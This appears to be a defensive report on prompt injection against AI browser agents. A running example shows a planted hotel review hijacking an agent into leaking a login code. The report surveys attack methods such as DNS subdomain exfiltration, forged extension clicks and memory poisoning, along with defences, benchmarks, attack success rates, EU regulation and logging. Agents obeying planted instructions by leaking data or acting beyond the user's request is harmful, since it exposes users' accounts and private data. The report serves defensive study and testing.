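Harm occurs when data moves between zones without adequate control. The stranger's review moves from the external network into the chat context, a movement Trail of Bits calls injection. The login code then moves from the mailbox into the chat context ("context in"), and the agent's reply carries it out to the stranger ("context out"). Blocking any of these three movements would stop the theft, but injection alone can still mislead the user.

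Data can also move from the chat context into the user's accounts. Trail of Bits built a page that made an agent open a login link, which silently signed the user into the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, thinking the account was their own.

### What seven agentic browsers allow

Roesner and Kohlbrenner compared what each agent reads, what it can do on a page and what it remembers. They tested Atlas both with and without its agent mode. Some of their results, from early 2026, were:

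| Product | Reads content embedded from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages for the user | Reads hidden passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | No |
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | If logged in |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
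| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

The four products that read embedded content can also type, so a hijacked agent could copy text from one site into a form on another. It could also follow instructions on one site to act on another, for example by submitting a form in the user's name.

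The researchers carried out data theft only on Atlas, where a page could steal data from a frame embedded in it and a frame could steal data from the page around it. Theft by a frame is more worrying because sites with private data usually prevent strangers from embedding them, but many of these sites carry advertisements in frames.

When the researchers asked the agents to do what a test page instructed, Atlas in agent mode complied, while Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet refused. The test was deliberately simple, so it doesn't show how often a skilled attacker would succeed. The comparison is better evidence of what a hijacked agent could do.

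Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not always tell whether an agent was unable to do something or had merely learned to refuse. Firefox's agent was clearly unable to read embedded frames. It received page content only when the user pressed a summary button, which sent the text of the outer page without the frames, so no wording in a review could make the agent read them. An assessor should look for this difference in the manufacturer's documentation, because a better-worded attack may overcome a refusal that depends on training.

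Claude for Chrome was the only product that could run its own scripts inside pages, including frames from other sites. In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now, while in their April 2026 FAQ they advise caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome.

### Permissions enforced outside the model

The simplest limit is ordinary code that checks each tool call. During a hotel search, the code might allow access to booking sites but block access to the mailbox, even if instructions planted in a web page cause the model to request it.

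Chrome for Developers recommends restricting an agent to sites relevant to the user's task, but deciding which sites are relevant is difficult. Google has described a similar mechanism for Chrome, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome judges relevance and whether malicious content could influence the judgement. If the model can add to the list of allowed sites after reading a review, the stranger who wrote the review can invent a reason to add the mailbox. It is safer to set the list from the user's request before the agent reads anything else, and to let only the user add sites later. This makes the agent less convenient. If the traveller wants a hotel near Thursday's meeting, for example, the agent has to stop and ask for access to the calendar.

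Trail of Bits found that an agent restricted to approved domains could still leak data by requesting an invented subdomain whose name contained it. Anyone watching unencrypted DNS lookups could read the data. The check therefore has to cover the complete address, not just the site's name.

Browser tools are also harder to control than tools with a single function. A click may follow a link, place an order or delete an account, and the software often can't predict which. The research system ceLLMate addresses this by having websites publish a map of what each type of request does, so that the browser can allow searches and block purchases. But Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, note that ceLLMate doesn't track what influenced the requests it allows. If the user has authorised a booking, a malicious review can still affect which hotel the agent books.

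A manufacturer could use a second model to classify tools, but the check would have some of a model's weaknesses. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such a classifier on 120 tools, deliberately including ambiguous ones. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the classifier missed 14% of the tools the ban should have covered. None of those tools had misleading descriptions, which a real attacker might write.

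### Separating sites, sessions and credentials

Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser that holds none of the user's cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. If the review contains an instruction to open the user's email, the agent gets only as far as the login page. The traveller loses member discounts and saved bookings, but the browser can restore some of these by asking them to log in again on a single site.

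Separation does not help when the malicious text and the private data are on the same site. Trail of Bits sent a user a malicious direct message on Instagram, and when the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent leaked names and message snippets from the same account. A booking site poses a similar risk if the agent is logged in, because it contains both strangers' reviews and the traveller's past bookings.

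As a longer-term solution, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of every site whose content has entered the conversation:

- While the list is empty, the agent may make requests freely.
- Once the list contains one site, the agent may contact only that site.
- Once the list contains two or more sites, the agent may make no further requests, because nobody can tell which site influenced it.

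Under this rule, the stranger would never get the login code, but the hotel agent could read only the first hotel's page. Starting with a web search would not help, because the results contain text from many sites, so the rule would immediately block further requests.

A less restrictive design would give each site its own isolated agent, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner suggest. Each agent could return only a price and a room type, and a separate program could sort the answers. The stranger's review could then corrupt at most one hotel's entry. This design limits flexibility because the manufacturer has to decide in advance which facts the agents may return, and a traveller who asks for "somewhere with character" needs more than a price.

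### Tracking where data came from

A manufacturer can also let the agent read several sites and check where each piece of data goes. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem, SOPBench, and a defence, SOPGuard.

SOPBench pairs ten kinds of page that hold private information, such as email, banking and airline accounts, with five sites where an attacker might collect it: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. The agent first carries out a task on the private page, then starts an ordinary task on the second page, where the attacker has hidden an instruction to copy the private data across. A run counts as a violation only if exactly the data the attacker wanted appears on the second page.

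Atlas violated the same-origin policy in 99 of 150 runs. Wang and colleagues could run BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, far more often, and its results varied widely by page. With GPT-5.4 as its model, handwritten attacks succeeded in 3% to 42% of runs on Reddit pages and in 81% to 100% on Google Forms. Much of the difference is probably because the attacker controls the whole form and the agent's task is already to fill it in. When an automated attacker refined the wording, the rates on Reddit rose to between 31% and 73%.

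SOPGuard adds a record of origins to the browser:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label naming the site.
2. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, the model identifies which stored texts it used, and the new text inherits their labels.
3. When the agent is about to type into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's site.
4. If any label differs, SOPGuard pauses the action and asks the user.

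In the hotel example, the login code carries the mailbox's label, so SOPGuard interrupts the agent before it can type the code into a reply on the booking site. When Wang and colleagues added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, the violation rate fell to zero across the whole benchmark. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, with no measurable loss in how well the agent completed them.

The second step is the weak point, because it relies on the same model the attacker is trying to mislead. The browser could avoid this by attaching the label of every visited site to everything the agent writes, but it would then interrupt the user constantly. Wang and colleagues tried attacks aimed at the labelling. The automated version succeeded slightly more often than ordinary attacks but needed many more attempts. They acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible and that smaller models label data less accurately.

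SOPGuard also checks only for data that crosses between sites. Zverev and colleagues argue that this is the wrong boundary. A malicious review could make the agent post the traveller's booking details as a comment on the same booking site, and many legitimate tasks need to move data between sites. The researchers tested several defences under the harsh assumption that an attacker could choose a model's output whenever it read untrusted text. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. This is compatible with the earlier result of zero because these attacks also included leaks within one site and unauthorised actions such as purchases.

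SPIDES labels individual parts of a page. A hotel site would mark its reviews as untrusted and the traveller's saved card as readable only by the traveller and the hotel. The agent at first sees placeholders instead of this content. A second model with no tools can summarise a review, but the agent receives the summary as another placeholder. The agent can ask to see the hidden text, but SPIDES then treats all the agent's later actions as influenced by untrusted content.

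SPIDES applies two tests before an action:

- **Trusted action:** no untrusted content has influenced the agent or the action.
- **Permitted flow:** the receiving site may read all the private data involved.

An action that could use the traveller's account, such as clicking "book", must pass the first test. An action that only sends data needs to pass any one of the tests. If an action does not pass, SPIDES asks the user.

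When the agent combines private data from several sources, only the readers that all the sources share may receive the result. For a message containing both a hotel booking and a login code from the mailbox, the permitted readers are

{user, hotel} ∩ {user, mail provider} = {user}

so the agent may not send the message to either company without approval, unless the request is free of untrusted influence.

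SPIDES blocked every attack in the test and completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of ordinary tasks. But it depends on websites labelling their content correctly, and a site that marks reviews as trusted removes the protection. It also interrupts the user more, averaging 1.84 approval requests per completed task compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. If the traveller asks the agent to read the reviews and book the best hotel, SPIDES always needs approval for the booking, because the reviews influenced the choice.

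Hiding instructions is not enough, because a page can supply a false fact without giving any instruction. In the same tests, between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks still succeeded this way against UCM, a competing design that lets the second model return only a restricted value, such as a number or an item from a fixed list. A fake review score would work in the same way.

### Restricting memory

An agent that remembers earlier tasks can carry false information from one site to another. Near the end of their experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet which animals a fictional person liked, and it combined facts from pages and conversations across the whole study. In an attack they describe, which needs no prompt injection, an agent reads a fake bank page that lists a false phone number, and perhaps even recognises the page as a fraud at the time. Weeks later the user asks for the bank's number,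 and the agent gives the false one because it no longer connects the number with the page.

A manufacturer can keep separate memories for separate sites, store the source with each entry and delete entries after the task. Nothing from the hotel review would then affect the traveller's later visit to the bank. The agent would also forget that the traveller likes quiet rooms, unless the traveller saved that preference directly. These limits don't help during the original task, when the review is still in the prompt. Annex I, as reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, requires a secure and easy way for users to delete their data permanently, but a user who wants to remove only the false entry has to find it first.

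### The rule of two

The rule of two is a shortcut that a buyer or regulator can apply from a description of what the agent does. The programmer Simon Willison had warned that an agent can leak private data if it has access to that data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, a combination he called the "lethal trifecta". Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) built on this idea. According to samsen-knowledge's *Agents Rule of Two*, the main change was to cover changes of state, such as purchases and altered files, as well as leaks. The name comes from an older rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, that code should not combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges.

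Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces Meta's version. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three requires human supervision. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for organisations. Its example of a forbidden design is an agent that receives email from anyone, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and replies automatically. The AEPD also counts changes to the agent's long-term memory as actions. It describes the rule as a starting point for cybersecurity that leaves other data protection questions open, such as whether the agent's information is accurate.

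Applied to ordinary tasks, the rule gives these results for an agent without supervision:

| Task | Untrusted input | Private data or accounts | Acts or communicates | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare hotel prices while logged out | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise today's emails, with links and sending disabled | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pay a regular bill using only the bank's own pages and details the user entered | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
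| Find a hotel near a meeting in the user's calendar | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Book the best-reviewed hotel with a saved card | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answer a hotel's email about arrival time | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add a flight to the calendar from an airline's email | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The rule therefore forbids many of the tasks people would want to give an agent with access to their accounts. It is also crude, because it treats adding a flight to a calendar like making a payment, even though a calendar mistake does little harm.

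A manufacturer can recover some of these tasks by splitting them into sessions. A logged-out agent could compare hotels, and a second agent could receive only the chosen hotel's name and the dates, then book it. The second agent never reads the review, so the stranger can't use it to direct that agent to the mailbox. However, the review may still have influenced the choice of hotel, and the hotel's own pages are also untrusted unless the manufacturer has reason to rely on them.

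The diagram that Conffab reproduces labels every combination of two properties "safe", which overstates their safety. An agent with no private data can still follow a page's instructions to post spam or make false reservations, and one that can only read and summarise can still give its user a false summary. Meta makes a weaker claim in its text, where it presents the rule as a way to avoid the most severe consequences.

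### Do confirmation prompts work?

SOPGuard, SPIDES and the rule of two all rely on a person to approve what the software cannot safely decide. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who always recognises an unsafe request, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier studies showing that people often overlook or ignore warnings and that frequent prompts make them less careful.

Agents already cause this kind of fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 105 of them, the way the user reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the problem. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a technical command without explaining what it would do to the user's files.

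Yan tested approval more directly with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

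| Who decided when to ask | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software asked about every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model chose which actions to ask about | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The user set rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

Rules written in advance gave the weakest protection because participants usually put off the decision. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions when prompted. The 66.8% figure may exaggerate the difference, since people who had banned a type of action never saw a prompt for it.

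Defenders of confirmation prompts reply that a product can reserve them for a few serious decisions. Yan's results partly support this. Among people asked to approve each action individually, 88% let the assistant phone the airport but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling, so they were paying some attention to consequences. Yet about a third let it read their bank transactions, and a similar share let it permanently delete a file. The group shown ten prompts was also no more careful than the group shown 18.

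The study could understate or overstate how careful users are. It lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money, so participants may have been less careful than usual, but they also had no time to develop the habits that months of prompts might create. The assistant's extra actions were plausible attempts to help, whereas a request to send a login code to a stranger might look more suspicious, unless the attacker made it seem routine.

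Another way to reduce prompts is to let one approval cover later actions within fixed limits. A traveller might approve any payment to one hotel up to €300, for example, and the agent would have to ask again before exceeding that amount. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a 16-person study of one such system, ConLeash. Thirteen participants already used AI agents at least weekly, so the group was probably more experienced with them than the average traveller.

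The wording of a prompt also needs protection. If the model writes it, a hijacked agent could describe the theft of a login code as a routine booking check. Ordinary code should fill in the recipient, the data and the amount from the action the software is about to carry out. The prompt should also appear where the agent can't click on it, in line with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's proposal to reserve some sensitive actions for real users.

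The hotel agent could reasonably show one prompt before payment, listing the hotel, the dates and the total price. The traveller knows what they meant to book and can check those details in a few seconds. No hotel search requires sending a login code to another website, so the software should refuse that action without asking.

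## Testing an agent before release

A manufacturer can test an agent's fixed limits much as it would test any other software. If the hotel agent's software is supposed to block access to the mailbox, the tester can send it a request to open the mailbox, as if an attacker had already hijacked the model, and check that the software refuses. The tester doesn't have to write a review that persuades the model to make the request. The result doesn't depend on chance and stays valid until someone changes the code.

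But the agent must keep some abilities that an attacker could misuse, such as choosing a hotel and perhaps paying for it. For these abilities, the main protection may be the model's own resistance to malicious text. The best available evidence of that resistance is an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wanted. A manufacturer can get a low rate by building a safe agent or by running an easy test, so an assessor needs to know how the test worked.

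### How an injection test works

A test of the hotel agent might run as follows:

1. The tester gives the agent an ordinary task, such as finding a room in Lisbon for under €150.
2. The tester plants an attack in something the agent will read along the way, such as a guest review.
3. The tester decides in advance what counts as success for the attacker.
4. The agent attempts the task many times, with different attacks.
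5. The tester counts how many attacks succeeded and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed.

How a tester defines a successful attack can change the measured success rate a lot. If the attack is meant to steal a login code, the tester could count it as successful when the agent opens the mailbox, when it reads the code, or only when the code appears in a public reply. The last definition gives the lowest rate, but an agent that opened the mailbox and then failed to find the code was still hijacked.

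The count of completed tasks matters because an agent that refuses to read any reviews will resist every attack in them. SPIDES, for example, stopped every attack in its test but left some ordinary tasks unfinished. A manufacturer that publishes only its attack success rate doesn't show how many ordinary tasks its agent failed to finish.

The test must also expose the agent to the attack. If the agent reads only three reviews and the malicious one is fourth, it will look robust without having resisted anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document released with the model in September, describes a browser test that avoids this problem. Anthropic chose environments in which the model always encounters the attack, and a program in each one checks whether the attack worked.

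Finally, the tester should use the product as customers will receive it. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in its product Claude Cowork, with and without two safeguards that are part of a setting called auto mode. One scans incoming content for injected instructions, and the other blocks dangerous tool calls. Cowork always scans incoming content, so the result without safeguards describes a version that nobody can use. That result may be closer to the situation of another company that buys the model and builds its own browser around it, but that company can't rely on the Cowork result and has to test its own product.

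### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The cheapest test uses a fixed set of attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, built one with the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. It collected attacks from public competitions, kept 1,804 that worked well across different models, and runs them in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a desktop computer. Every agent faces the same attacks, so the test is easy to repeat. But a manufacturer can train a model to resist familiar attacks without making it much better at resisting new ones, and Anthropic warns that fixed sets can create a false sense of security.

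An adaptive attacker watches how the agent responds and changes the attack. Gray Swan also makes an automated attacker of this kind, called Shade, which improves through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded against models using extended reasoning:

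| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with incoming content scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

An attacker with 15 attempts at a coding scenario in Gray Swan's fixed set, by contrast, succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time. The fixed set uses different scenarios, so the attacker's skill may not explain the whole difference. The two Shade columns are a better comparison because only the attacker changed. Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but less safe against the stronger one.

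Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test rather than a forecast. Shade trained on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair objection to treating 56.87% as the rate users will experience. The test was lenient in one respect, though, because Gray Swan trained the earlier attacker against older Claude models and ran it unchanged against the new ones, so it could not adapt to their particular weaknesses.

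The coding results also show that it can be hard to tell which model a test has measured. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request as possible hacking, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests. With the stronger one, it answered about 64%, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8 rather than through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

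Fable 5.1 is not necessarily immune, since the filters may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. But a filter meant to stop users from misusing the model appears to have made the agent easier for strangers to hijack. A manufacturer that tested only the advertised model would have missed this.

### Current results for browser agents

Anthropic's September browser test used 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each. Professional testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

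| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with any success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

The zeros are encouraging, and Anthropic checked by hand that every successful attack was in a low-severity scenario. But the attackers didn't adapt to the newer models or to auto mode, so this is closer to a fixed test than to the Shade experiments. The browser results also lack a matching task completion rate, so they don't show how often auto mode blocked something the user wanted.

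The 1.4% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 in November 2025 is now mainly of historical interest. It came from an in-house attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic measured 8.0% for the model alone, so most of the protection came from the safeguards around it. Progress since then has been quick but uneven:

- **February 2026:** Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test but did badly when it controlled a desktop through the screen. The trade publication VentureBeat reported that one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.
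- **July 2026:** No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software, according to the technology news site The Decoder.
- **September 2026:** In a desktop test with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, Shade succeeded against Fable 5.1 twice in 2,800 attempts. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.
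- **October 2026:** The improvement reached cheaper models. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, covered the release of Claude Haiku 5.5.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November, so even the September figures are for a model that is no longer the newest.

OpenAI and Google have published less than Anthropic that a buyer of an agentic browser could use. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for the leading models of spring 2026, and only Anthropic's included a result for browsers. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to outside services, and Google gave no injection result for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI later added results for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026)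 reported few failures when attacks came directly through chat, but more when they came through tools and outside content, as they would for the hotel agent.

Independent results, such as Wang and colleagues' tests of Atlas, fill some of the gap. Gray Swan's fixed test set covers several companies' models, though it isn't specific to browsers. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most other companies' models. Gray Swan ran the tests, but Anthropic published the figures.

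### Why the laboratories' figures can't be ranked

These percentages can't be compared directly because they measure different things. VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for coding, tool use, desktop control and browsing, and showed how some of them rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use. Meta used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks. A model that resists known attacks on connectors may do badly against new attacks in a browser.

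Even within one test, the reported rate depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. In Fable 5.1's browser test without safeguards, 2.64% of attack attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 9.1% of scenarios. Both figures are correct, so a company can publish only the smaller one without saying anything false.

The test itself also changes. In July, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's fixed set. By September, its rate was 4.8% on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. This increase does not necessarily mean that Opus 5 had become less safe. Someone who compared one company's July figure with another's September figure could easily rank their models in the wrong order.

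Gray Swan's comparison across companies is the best available ranking, but the test conditions weren't identical. The Claude models were tested without their injection safeguards, while Anthropic understands that Gray Swan reached other companies' models through their public services, which may have had their own safeguards. Anthropic also leaves out models that contestants attacked in the public contests, since models tend to do worse on attacks tailored to them. Gray Swan later found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used extended reasoning.

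Anthropic publishes a 56.87% attack success rate because it commissioned a very strong attacker. A company that runs a weaker test can report a much lower rate, so if buyers or regulators reward the lowest percentage, companies will learn to run weaker tests. A fairer comparison would have one outside tester attack every product as sold, with the same number of attempts and the same definition of success.

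### What a low rate can prove

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1% and k = 100, the chance of at least one success is about 63%, so an attacker who can post a hundred reviews is likely to succeed even if each attempt has a low chance of working. The risk also grows with the number of agents that read a review. If 100,000 travellers' agents read one malicious review and each has a 0.1% chance of following it, about 100 agents will be hijacked.

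A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent tests would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit with 95% confidence, so a manufacturer that wants to show a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 tests without a single success.

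Fable 5.1's browser result with auto mode, zero successes in 1,100 attempts, would give an upper limit of about 0.27% if the attempts were independent. But the test made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Without safeguards, the 29 successes occurred in only ten scenarios, whereas independent attempts would have spread them over about 26. In the worst case, where all ten attempts at a scenario give the same result, the test contains only 110 independent observations, and the upper limit is 2.7%. The limit that the result can support is therefore somewhere between these two figures. To narrow this range, the manufacturer needs to test more scenarios, not just make more attempts at the old ones.

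Differences between scenarios also make the first formula too pessimistic. If attacks never succeed in half of all scenarios and succeed 2% of the time in the other half, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in only 43% of them, while the formula gives 63%. Real data follow this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If the attempts were independent, the rates for ten and a hundred would be about 38% and 99%.

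An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the chance of success, p, rises from one attempt to the next, and a manufacturer that measured p with first attempts will underestimate the danger. The attacker can also practise on their own copy of the product, where nobody counts the failures, and post only the review that works. The same wording may then work on thousands of users at once.

A more basic limit of the rule of three is that it applies only to attacks like those in the test. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), the security researcher wunderwuzzi discusses a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company. The company tried 72 scenarios ten times each on Anthropic's coding agent and recorded no successes, which would put the success rate below about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. In a small sample, wunderwuzzi's own attack on the same agent succeeded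 60% to 80% of the time. Both results can be right because the commissioned test did not include that attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution about its alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

A convincing file of evidence for the hotel agent would therefore include both kinds of test. Direct checks would show that the software blocks access to the mailbox whatever the model requests. Adaptive attacks on the finished product would then measure the remaining risk, such as how often a review can change the agent's choice of hotel. The manufacturer would report the number of scenarios, the number of attempts allowed, the severity of each successful attack and the share of ordinary bookings completed.

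### The ban on "known exploitable vulnerabilities"

Every manufacturer of a web agent knows about prompt injection, and many have measured it. Authorities will therefore have to decide how the CRA's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities applies to it.

The definitions in Article 3 of the CRA support a strict reading of the requirement. A vulnerability includes any weakness or susceptibility that a cyber threat can exploit, and it is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. Prompt injection seems to meet both definitions. Chaikin and Sahib exploited it in a browser that people were already using, and OpenAI describes it as an open challenge for agent security. The wording of the requirement also supports a strict reading, because it uses "without" where others in the same list use "minimise" or "reduce". Read this way, the requirement would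 prohibit any agent that can be hijacked, which at present means every agent that reads untrusted content and can act on it.

The risk-based reading relies on the words that introduce the list, which tie every requirement to the manufacturer's own risk assessment. The Commission's July 2026 guidance also supports this reading. According to Orrick, it accepts that manufacturers can't eliminate all cybersecurity risk and allows a sale if they have sufficiently addressed the remaining risk. It also covers requirements that are incompatible with a product's nature, for which the manufacturer has to document the constraint, assess the risk and compensate with other measures. Orrick mentions this when discussing complex systems that are hard to modify, so a manufacturer who applied it to agents would be extending it somewhat beyond that context.

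The risk-based reading is more convincing, partly because the Commission lists browsers with AI agents among the important products, and it would be odd to prescribe an assessment procedure for products that could never pass it. The Commission can't change the meaning of the CRA through such a list, and the Court of Justice could still disagree. But under the strict reading, the court would have to ban a category of products that the Commission plainly expects to be sold.

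Even on this reading, a company may not set the acceptable level of risk under the guidance by its own tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures can't deal with a risk adequately, the company may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For example, a company that can't stop its hotel agent from leaking login codes could not just describe the problem in the manual and start selling.

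If "known" refers to particular attacks, an assessor can apply the requirement to each test finding separately. Suppose that testing the hotel agent before release produces three findings:

| Finding | How the requirement could apply |
|---|---|
| A review makes the agent post a login code from the mailbox | This is a known exploitable vulnerability on either reading. The manufacturer should close the path from the mailbox to the website before sale. |
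| A review moves one hotel to the top of the list in 2% of attempts | There is no path to close, because ranking hotels is the task. On the risk-based reading, the manufacturer has to reduce the risk, tell users about it and limit the consequences. |
| An attack works only after the tester disables a safeguard that users can't turn off | The attack isn't exploitable in practice in this product. It could be in another company's product that uses the same model without the safeguard. |

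Training the model to ignore that particular review isn't enough to address the first finding, because the attacker can reword the review and the manufacturer would still know that the attack path exists.

The CRA's testing duty should prevent this approach from rewarding companies that test weakly. Without that duty, a company that hired a strong attacker would have to fix the vulnerabilities it discovered, while a company that reran last year's test would know of none to fix. The duty requires manufacturers to test their products effectively and regularly, and the guidance says that mechanically repeating the same tests doesn't satisfy it, because new threats may require new tests. That passage concerns the support period, but it would make little sense to accept a weaker test before release than afterwards. An assessor who sees a low attack success rate should therefore ask who the attacker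 was and what they were allowed to try. If the test used only old attacks, a low rate doesn't show that the agent is free of exploitable vulnerabilities.

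## Monitoring agents in use and reporting attacks

Once an agent is in use, its manufacturer or deployer will learn of a successful attack only if somebody notices the harm or the agent's records show it. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns, from these records or otherwise, that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours.

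### Why an ordinary log misses a hijack

Suppose the stranger's review has led the agent to post the traveller's login code as a public reply. The mail provider's log records that the traveller's browser, already logged in, opened one message. The booking site's log records that the traveller's account posted a reply. Both actions came from the usual device and network address while the traveller was online, so checking for logins from unfamiliar places, which is how security teams often catch account thieves, would find nothing. A browser log of pages opened and buttons pressed would help only if it separated the agent's clicks from the traveller's.

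A record can reveal a hijack only if it connects each action to what the agent had read beforehand. The agent's software can keep this record because it carries out every tool call and adds every result to the prompt.

| What to record | In the hotel case | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Compare hotel prices for a weekend | The task did not require email |
| The source and text of everything the agent read | A hotel page with hidden text in a guest review | Someone other than the user wrote an instruction |
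| Tool calls | Open the mailbox, read the code, post a reply | When the agent left its task |
| Approvals | None | The traveller did not agree to any of this |
| Outcome | The code appears in a public reply | What leaked, and where |

Software can use this record to raise an alarm when an agent opens a mailbox during a hotel search. Some alarms will be false, since a traveller may have asked the agent to log in to the booking site and fetch the emailed code. The alarm will also miss an attack in which the review only makes the agent move one hotel to the top of the list. Every tool call then fits the task, and only the text the agent read would show that something was wrong.

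The log should hold the text the model received, since a screenshot or the page's address may not be enough. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) found in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that about 70% of the injections they collected from the web were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, such as headers, comments and metadata, so a screenshot would miss them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page whose scripts assembled a hidden instruction only after a delay, when a security scanner might already have finished. An investigator who downloads such a page a week later may find nothing, and someone who posts an injection in a review can delete it before anyone investigates.

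Logs of approvals should record whether each click was physical or generated by a script, which browsers can distinguish. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Manifold Security used one browser extension to forge a click in another, Claude for Chrome, and make it read the user's Gmail. Claude for Chrome didn't check whether the click was real, so a simple log would have shown a command from the user.

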